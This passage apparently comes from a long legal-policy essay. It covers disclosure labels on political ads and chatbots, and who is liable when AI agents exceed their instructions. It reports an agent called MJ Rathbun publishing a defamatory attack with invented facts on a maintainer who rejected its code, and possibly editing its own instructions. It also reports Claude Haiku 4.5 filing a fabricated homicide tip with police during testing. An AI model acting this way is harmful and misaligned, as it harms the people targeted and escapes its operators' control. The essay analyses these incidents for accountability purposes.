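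Fuller notices make people warier but do little to weaken the advertisement. Dobber, Kruikemeier and colleagues (*Shielding citizens?*, 2023) tested several notices on 1,331 people, including designs based on the EU's Digital Services Act and the Honest Ads Act, a US bill. Both of those designs made people more alert to attempts to persuade them, but the researchers thought the notices were unlikely to make the advertisements less effective.

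The name itself may matter more than the design of the notice. *Examining the effect of disclaimer options on the effectiveness of group advertising* cites two studies which found that groups that hide their donors have an advantage over candidates when they run attack advertisements, and that naming their largest donors can reduce it. It also describes law professor Heather Gerken's proposal that such a group's advertisements should say it "does not disclose the identity of its donors". This evidence favours rules like Arizona's, which trace money to its source, over a notice that names only "Citizens for a Better Tomorrow".

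### Sponsored answers inside a chatbot

Newer experiments put the sponsorship inside the conversation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly designated a fifth of the titles in a real catalogue as sponsored, then let 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book from it to keep. Some participants used an ordinary search page and others a chatbot. The researchers then asked participants whether they had noticed any steering and which books it had favoured. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed nothing.

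| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

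The warning and labels reduced the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. As with basic income, hiding the persuasion made it weaker, though the secretive chatbot still did nearly twice as well as the search page. The choice mattered little to most participants, since only 30 to 39 percent kept their book when offered a dollar instead. People might pay more attention to a label when the choice matters more to them.

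An experiment on investments gives some reason to doubt that naming the sponsor changes what people believe. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two imaginary index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share of people choosing the better one by almost 30 percentage points. It was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest, which makes this the strongest evidence against relying on sponsor notices.

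### Telling people that the bot wants to change their minds

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did find a notice that weakened the chatbot's effect. A third group in their experiment saw the same AI label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue and an order to conceal its aim. Their support rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it.

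A much vaguer warning had a similar effect. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that people can prompt chatbots to persuade and that chatbots may present information selectively. The warning cut attitude change by about 48 percent. In one of the two experiments, adding which side the chatbot would take to the warning made no detectable difference. Trust in generative AI as a whole did not fall significantly.

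It is unclear why these warnings worked when "Sponsored" labels did not. Both warnings prepared people for a one-sided argument, whereas a sponsored book might still be a good book. People may also be more guarded about politics than about shopping. In the British experiment, much of the effect may have come from disclosing that the chatbot had been told to hide its aim, which no real campaign would volunteer. The American warning worked without that disclosure, which suggests that it isn't essential.

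Neither experiment named a sponsor. A voter who learned that a drug company was paying for the bot might discount its arguments more heavily or ignore the name, as the investors ignored the bank's. A campaign text could include both kinds of information: "Automated message. Lakeshore Action pays for this chat to persuade you to vote against Senator Jones." Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that people may get used to such notices and that a sponsor can misstate its purpose.

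Halving persuasion is not always an improvement. The same warning might make people resist a health department's accurate bot as much as a misleading one. The political experiments measured how much people's views changed, not whether they ended up better informed. The investment experiment had a right answer, and disclosure didn't help people find it.

### What happens to messages without a label

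Labels can affect how people judge unlabelled messages. People find items without a credibility warning more believable when other items carry one, which researchers call the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports, in its summary of earlier research, that the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy.

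AI labels can cause a similar problem. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study in which labels on AI-generated pictures made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with those pictures. But participants became more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made pictures, and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled ones. The Debrief reported an experiment with more than 400 people in which an AI label on science posts made misinformation more credible and accurate information less credible. This is one fairly small study, and it conflicts with Wittenberg and colleagues, who found that labels reduced belief in misleading images.

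Sponsor notices could plausibly have the same side effect, though these experiments did not test them. Readers who get used to seeing a name on paid advertisements may assume that unsigned posts, such as those from Lakeshore Action's 500 automated accounts, are the opinions of ordinary people. This risk grows as the notices become more effective, since people who never look at disclaimers cannot draw conclusions from a missing one.

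### Reasons that don't depend on changing minds

Campaign Legal Center's *Questions Remain Regarding New FEC Digital Ad Rules* supports "paid for by" notices partly because people have a right to know who is spending money to influence voters, a claim no experiment could refute. It also argues that the notices help voters judge a message's credibility. The evidence for that is weak, because most people overlook the notices and those who read them often don't change their minds.

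A notice can also be useful even when hardly any voters read it. The name on One Nation's Meta advertisements led reporters to its imitation newspapers, and Florida's prosecutors can use such a name to decide whom to charge. A sponsor that expects reporters and rivals to read its name may be more careful about what its bot says, though none of these experiments measured that.

These benefits come from searchable records, so they are at least as strong a reason for advertising archives and disclosure reports as for notices on the message. An archive entry can also name the sponsor without spoiling a satirist's joke. No public archive holds text messages, so a name in the first message is the only record of the sponsor that a voter has and can forward to a reporter or regulator.

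The experiments could also affect how courts treat these laws. A sponsor fighting a new rule could cite the eye-tracking study to argue that voters don't use disclaimers, contrary to what the Supreme Court assumed in *Citizens United*. A state could answer with the experiments on warnings, but those support requiring a statement that the bot is trying to persuade, not requiring the sponsor's name. Courts would probably be more reluctant to make a sponsor warn that its chatbot may be biased than to make it give its name, because the warning is an accusation and the name is a plain fact.

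## Who answers when an AI agent goes beyond its instructions

Someone who is harmed by a bot's words and learns who sponsored it knows whom to sue, but the sponsor may reply that it never told the bot to say that. This reply was seldom believable when campaigns wrote scripts, but it is more believable when an AI agent runs for days with little supervision, choosing what to write, where to post it and sometimes whom to write about.

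### MJ Rathbun

In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. The project was getting many poor contributions from AI agents and accepted new code only if a human could show that they understood it. The agent responded with a 1,100-word attack on Shambaugh, which it published and linked to from the page where he had turned down its code.

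Shambaugh described the attack in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), which the AI Incident Database reprints. The agent had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and the wider web for personal information, and it presented invented details as fact. It accused him of discriminating against AI contributors and blamed his decision on "insecurity, plain and simple". It later posted an apology but left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects. About a quarter of commenters on the dispute took the agent's side, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

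The agent's operator came forward anonymously about six days later, in a statement that Shambaugh quoted in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward* (2026). The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents on one's own computer. It worked inside an isolated virtual machine and had its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. Scheduled reminders prompted the agent to find projects, write code and answer comments. It also kept a blog, which the operator could read instead of getting messages.

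Most of the operator's messages were a line long, such as "what code did you fix?" When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted. The operator's statement does say "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the surrounding sentences suggest a missing "not". When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator did not explain why.

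OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file. The file in this case described the agent as a "scientific programming God!" and included the lines "Have strong opinions", "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". It prohibited being an asshole and leaking private things, and added that "everything else is fair game". It did not mention attacking anyone, and it contained none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training. The file also included an invitation for the agent to edit it. The operator did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared or changed, so the agent may have written the instructions that best explain what it did.

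Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the attack without the operator ordering, reviewing or approving it. The agent's posts came too fast for a person to have written, and their style was unlike the operator's. He put the chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack at 20 percent, because the operator was anonymous, had released no private logs and may have wanted attention. He assigned the remaining 5 percent to a human pretending to be an AI, citing an early estimate that humans posing as bots produced 54 percent of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

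These are the victim's own estimates, though he had little reason to favour the explanation most lenient to the operator. The agent's account was active continuously for 59 hours, which shows that software ran most of it. But the attack took only an hour or two of that time, and in a later interview, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh accepted that someone could have steered the agent for part of it. Willison (2026), in a blog post about the case, thought an OpenClaw bot might well carry out such an attack on its own, but pointed out that prompting one to do so is trivial.

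### A tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, claiming to have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic disclosed this in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which also describes cases in which Claude ran commands on other people's servers and got around fees.

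Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model was choosing and performing example tasks on random webpages during an automated test. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out forms. The model left the name and contact fields blank and wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

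Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police in early October. The police found it in their records only after that, and confirmed that it had gone to spam and never reached an investigator (Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)). They called the delay unacceptable and objected to an AI system presenting fabricated information as though it came from a person who knew something about a homicide.

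Anthropic was the developer, operator and sponsor, so no other company could share the blame. But the tip was not Anthropic's statement in the way a texting bot's argument is a campaign's, because the company had no opinion about the murder and nothing to tell the police. Anthropic explained that the model seemed to be producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. Proxy assertion, in which one party speaks through another, does not fit either, because an officer reading the form would have assumed it came from a witness, not from Anthropic.

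The tip is better described as Anthropic's conduct than as its speech. The company sent a program onto live websites with instructions that left it free to submit forms, and the false report resulted. The police did not need to decide whose assertion the report was before complaining to the company.

### Four possible rules

A law could hold sponsors responsible only for what they told an AI agent to do. This would protect them from liability for actions they didn't expect, but it would also reward them for giving vague instructions and not checking what the agent does. For example, a sponsor could limit their liability by telling the agent, "you respond, dont ask me."

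The law could instead hold sponsors liable for harm that a careful person would have foreseen and taken reasonable steps to prevent. This is roughly ordinary negligence law, under which the general kind of harm must have been foreseeable, but not the exact sentence the agent produced. The victim has to show what a careful sponsor would have done differently.

Vicarious liability would go further and make sponsors answer for whatever a bot did in serving their purposes, however careful they had been. An employer is generally not liable for a crash on a driver's private trip, but some courts have held employers liable more broadly. In *Bushey v. United States* (1968), a drunken Coast Guard sailor returning to his ship opened valves that flooded part of the drydock. A federal appeals court made the government pay, although the sailor was not serving his employer's purposes, because damage by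 sailors coming back from leave was a characteristic risk of keeping a crew there. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), a paper on accountability for machine learning, cites the decision.

Under strict liability, sponsors would answer for everything their AI agents do, including harm the sponsors could not have prevented and acts that did not benefit them. American law already treats people who use explosives or keep wild animals in much the same way.

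Suppose that Lakeshore Action, the imaginary super PAC, hires Northgate to run a bot against Senator Jones, and that one of four things goes wrong:

| What the bot does | Only what it ordered | What was foreseeable | What served its purpose | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a script Lakeshore Action wrote, which misreports a vote | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Argues from accurate notes about a missed vote and tells a voter that Jones "refused" to fund the hospital | Arguable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
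| Invents a theft conviction for a shopkeeper who supports Jones | Not liable | Liable unless it took reasonable precautions | Liable | Liable |
| Starts its own campaign against a power line and accuses an engineer of faking a safety study | Not liable | Depends on how much freedom the bot had | Not liable | Liable |

The scripted bot is an easy case under every rule, because Lakeshore Action chose the words and could have looked up the vote. In the missed-vote case, a court applying the narrowest rule would have to decide whether a sponsor that orders an argument also orders the sentences in it. It probably does when the sponsor supplied the facts and the aim, and the bot only pushed them further than a careful writer would.

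The case is harder if the bot invents the theft conviction. Lakeshore Action could hardly call this unforeseeable, because campaign vendors know that language models make things up. But it might prove that Northgate had barred the bot from discussing private individuals, tested it and read samples of its conversations. The shopkeeper might then get nothing under the foreseeability rule. Under vicarious liability, Lakeshore Action would still pay, because the bot made the false claim to win a vote.

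The power line case reverses the results under the two rules. The new campaign did nothing for Lakeshore Action, so vicarious liability in its usual form would not apply. But if Northgate had let the bot open accounts and post anywhere without checks, something like this was foreseeable. Neither rule is therefore stricter in every case. A careful sponsor whose bot lies while doing its job fares better under the foreseeability rule, while a careless sponsor whose bot abandons its job fares better under vicarious liability.

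### Applying the rules to the two real cases

Vicarious liability for MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh would depend on how a court described the operator's purpose. The operator wanted bug fixes, but the agent attacked Shambaugh for rejecting its code and, in a comment linking to the attack, urged him to "judge the code, not the coder". If the operator's purpose was to fix bugs, the attack fell outside it, and the case would resemble the power line case. If the purpose was to get fixes accepted, the attack was a disgraceful way of pursuing it.

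Foreseeability depends partly on when the agent was set up. Shambaugh knew of no earlier case of an agent attacking a maintainer's reputation outside a laboratory, and hindsight can make the attack seem more predictable than it was. Still, an agent with a blog, strong opinions and nobody checking its posts was likely to quarrel with somebody. Anyone who now sets up an agent the same way has the Rathbun case as a warning.

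Shambaugh's odds matter most if sponsors are responsible only for what they ordered. His figures imply a 25 percent chance that a human wrote, ordered or approved the attack. A civil claimant normally has to show that a claim is more likely than not to be true, so he would lose under that rule. The operator has the messages that might change the odds. Courts could reduce this unfairness by presuming that an operator who kept no logs gave the order, much as American judges can already let a jury draw conclusions from one side's destruction of evidence.

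The six days matter under every rule, because an operator who learns about a post and leaves it up has chosen to do so. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California appeals court let a woman's claim against a tavern's owners go to a jury because the bartender knew about an insult to her on the men's room wall and had not removed it. By the time MJ Rathbun's operator told the agent to act more professional, the operator knew that the agent had linked to a post and that people were angry about it. The reasoning in *Hellar* could make the operator responsible for harm done after that point, but not for harm done when the first people read the post.

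The operator would not owe damages for the word "insecurity" under any rule, because American defamation law generally protects opinions. Shambaugh's claim would rest on the details that the agent invented and stated as fact.

The police tip gives different results again. Nobody at Anthropic ordered it, but vicarious liability would cover it because filling in a form was the sort of task the model was supposed to perform. The tip was also foreseeable, because a program that performs tasks on random webpages will come across forms, and Anthropic had already thought about risky actions when it wrote the list of forbidden ones.

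### Wrongs that depend on what someone knew

Vicarious liability holds one person responsible for another's wrong, so the other person must have committed one. In *Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing* (1974), an Ohio newspaper ran a feature on a family whose father had died in a bridge collapse. The reporter described the widow's appearance and mood, although she had not been there when he visited. The Supreme Court upheld her damages against the publisher because the reporter knew he was inventing the scene and had written it as part of his job. If a chatbot had invented the same scene, there would have been no employee's knowledge of the falsehood to attribute to the publisher.

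In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin point out that many laws on speech, copyright and crime make liability depend on intention, and AI programs do not have intentions as people do. If the law did not adapt, people could become immune from liability by using a program in place of a human. Ayres and Balkin propose that courts either treat the program as intending the foreseeable results of what it does, or drop intention and apply an objective standard such as reasonable care. Either way, the people who design, deploy and use the program would be responsible. They argue that no one should owe less care because software has replaced a person.

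*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* groups them with scholars who apply a "duck test", which treats software as a legal agent because it looks and acts like one. This criticism seems fair for their vocabulary but weakens their conclusion less. A court can hold a company to the standard that would apply if an employee had done the work, without pretending that the software is an employee.

The police tip shows that ascribing intention to a model can be a fair way to decide who bears a cost, but not whom to punish. Pennsylvania makes it a crime to pretend to give the police information about an offence while knowing that one has none, and anyone who had typed that tip by hand would fit the description. A court could treat the model as intending to pass for a witness, since an officer would foreseeably read the form that way. If the police had wasted time investigating, that would be a reasonable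 basis for making Anthropic repay the cost. It would be a poor reason to convict an employee who learned of the tip ten weeks later, because criminal punishment should depend on what the accused person actually knew.

American free-speech law also limits a campaign's liability for what its bot says. If a candidate sues for defamation, a court could not conclude that the campaign knew of the lie just because the bot's errors were foreseeable. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court barred states from imposing defamation liability without fault when private people sue, a rule that still applies at least to matters of public concern. Campaigns therefore cannot be held strictly liable for much of the harm their bots are likely to do.

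Operators could try to benefit from these limits by not checking what their agents do. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) cites two cases relevant to this tactic. In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), the court held that eBay's general knowledge that some sellers offered fake jewellery did not make it responsible for listings it had not identified. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), the same appeals court held that deliberately avoiding knowledge of particular infringements can count as having it. "You respond, dont ask me" sounds like deliberate avoidance. But a person can deliberately avoid confirming only what they already suspect, and nothing suggests that MJ Rathbun's operator suspected an attack was coming.

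*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes two ways of adapting the law that resemble those of Ayres and Balkin: defining "intent" for algorithms, and asking what a "reasonable robot" would have done. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026) explores measuring how far a system functions as if it had intentions. The reasonable-robot test gives a quick answer about the police tip, because no reasonable system claims to remember a street it has never seen. The test is less useful when decisions are harmless individually but destructive together, which *Superintelligence and Law* warns could happen with billions of agents. A campaign bot that slightly distorts the truth in each of 100,000 conversations might pass the test every time.

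### The limits of agency law

The rules on human legal agents are the obvious model for deciding who answers when an AI agent goes beyond its instructions. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt examines how far those rules reach. Kolt uses them to analyze AI agents without trying to apply them directly, and reports an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be legal agents under the common law.

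The lens does highlight familiar problems. A principal usually knows less than its legal agent about what is happening, has to decide how much discretion to allow, cannot be sure of the agent's loyalty and may find that the agent has handed the work to someone else. Principals respond by setting pay to encourage good work, checking up on agents and dismissing or suing those who misbehave. Pay and the threat of dismissal don't motivate software, and few people could read everything a fast system writes. MJ Rathbun's operator gave the agent wide discretion and also gave up checking, the one remedy that still works on software.

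The legal concept of authority also fits poorly. A human assistant told to "respond how you want" has permission to do what they reasonably believe the boss would want. Most people would understand that this excludes publishing a smear against a volunteer, so an assistant who published one would be acting without authority. A court can't ask what MJ Rathbun reasonably believed. It could ask what a human would have understood, but then the operator's careless phrasing becomes a defence, because any sensible human would have known not to take it literally.

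Some of the scholars Kolt surveys think the case for applying agency law grows stronger as AI systems become more autonomous, because they become more like employees and less like tools. But Simon Chesterman, quoted by Kolt, thinks that agency "ceases to be useful at precisely the point" where AI's speed, autonomy and opacity cause the most trouble. Chesterman is more persuasive about doctrines such as authority and loyalty, which assume that the agent has a mind. The principle that whoever benefits from delegated work should bear its risks doesn't require that assumption, and a legislature could adopt it without calling the software an agent.

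### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to lawsuits against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. It bars defendants from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The tribunal in the Air Canada case had already rejected a similar defense, and Utah had barred one under its consumer protection laws, but California's law covers civil claims of any kind.

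AB 316 does not bar a defendant's other arguments, so Lakeshore Action could still say that it was careful, that no one could have foreseen the bot's claim, that the bot's words did no harm, or that somebody else was at fault. The law therefore creates no new liability and does not choose among the four rules. But it is hardest to reconcile with the rule that sponsors answer only for what they ordered, because "I never told it to" is close to the argument the law forbids.

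A defendant who is barred from arguing that the AI acted by itself may instead argue that its behaviour was unforeseeable, and call an expert to explain how unpredictable such systems are. The evidence would be much the same, but the defendant would have to connect it to what a careful person would have expected. That is harder for someone who chose an unpredictable system and left it unsupervised.

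The law defines artificial intelligence but not "used," so it is unclear whether a sponsor has "used" a bot that another firm runs for it. Northgate clearly uses the bot. Lakeshore Action supplied the notes and the aim, but it might argue that it only bought a service. Even if a court accepted this, Lakeshore Action could still face a claim that it chose or supervised Northgate badly.

### Sponsor, operator and developer

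The police tip involved one company, but most AI-amplified speech passes through several. A sensible first question is who could have prevented the harm most easily. Lakeshore Action is responsible for false or slanted notes. Northgate decides what the bot may do, tests it and can read its conversations, so it should bear most of the cost if the bot starts a new campaign on its own. Northgate might also be responsible for an invented conviction, as might the developer if it knew that its model fabricated accusations much more often than advertised.

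Sponsors can easily avoid liability under existing law. Someone who hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongs, so Lakeshore Action could hire a small firm with no assets, exercise no control over it, and leave the shopkeeper with a claim the firm couldn't pay. Ordinary vicarious liability would make this worse by rewarding sponsors for supervising less. A statute could fix this by making the sponsor liable for the operator's bot, however their contract describes the relationship.

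Legislators would then have to decide who bears the loss when one party cannot pay. Under joint and several liability, the shopkeeper could collect the full amount from Lakeshore Action, which could try to recover a share from Northgate. If each party owed only its own share, the shopkeeper would lose whatever Northgate could not pay. Joint and several liability is better for the victim, and the sponsor can protect itself by choosing a solvent operator or requiring it to carry insurance. For autonomous machines such as driverless cars, David Vladeck went further in *Machines Without Principals* (2014). He would let courts treat the companies behind a machine as one common enterprise, so that a victim would not have to prove which of them went wrong.

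Shambaugh wrote that whoever deploys an agent is responsible in theory, but that finding out whose computer it runs on is impossible in practice. The identifiers that some researchers propose for AI agents would help only if operators used them. Developers are easy to find and have money, but they may see little of what an agent does. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun rotated between companies, so each developer saw a fragment of the agent's work. Making any one of them pay for everything the agent did would punish a company for a risk it could hardly see. Liability would make more sense for a company that ignored clear signs that someone was preparing an attack with its model.

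### Whether strict rules deter harmless use

Critics of strict rules worry about people like a nurse who lets a chatbot answer questions about her hospital. If she were responsible for every sentence it wrote, she might turn it off for fear of one mistake, and the public would lose many accurate answers.

The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Smith v. California* (1959), when it struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for having obscene books whether or not they knew what was in them. The Court reasoned that booksellers would stock only books they had inspected, and that the public would lose access to lawful books as well. By the same logic, a sponsor liable for every reply would let its bots send only replies it had read in advance, which would rule out live conversation.

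Supporters of strict rules reply that these rules require payment only when a bot injures someone, and that the victim would otherwise bear the cost. In the early 1960s the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that those who run an activity should pay for the accidents it causes, so that its prices reflect its true cost. On that view, if a texting service becomes too expensive once it covers the damage it does to shopkeepers, its earlier price was too low. Bookshops are also an imperfect comparison, because a bookseller distributes what others have finished writing, while a campaign commissions new arguments for its own benefit.

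The reply is convincing for campaigns and companies, which can spread the cost through insurance or prices. It is unconvincing for the nurse, who earns nothing from the bot and could lose her savings in one lawsuit. She would fear the lawsuit even if she were likely to win.

A negligence rule with specific precautions would suit the nurse better. The law could presume that people were careful if they kept the bot to a stated subject, had a person approve anything it published about a named individual, read a sample of its conversations and corrected errors promptly. Sponsors who pay for bots on a large scale could also face vicarious liability, within the limits that *Gertz* sets for defamation. The nurse could meet these conditions in about an hour a week. MJ Rathbun's operator met none of them, and the one clear precaution in the setup, an isolated virtual machine, protected only the operator's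 own data.
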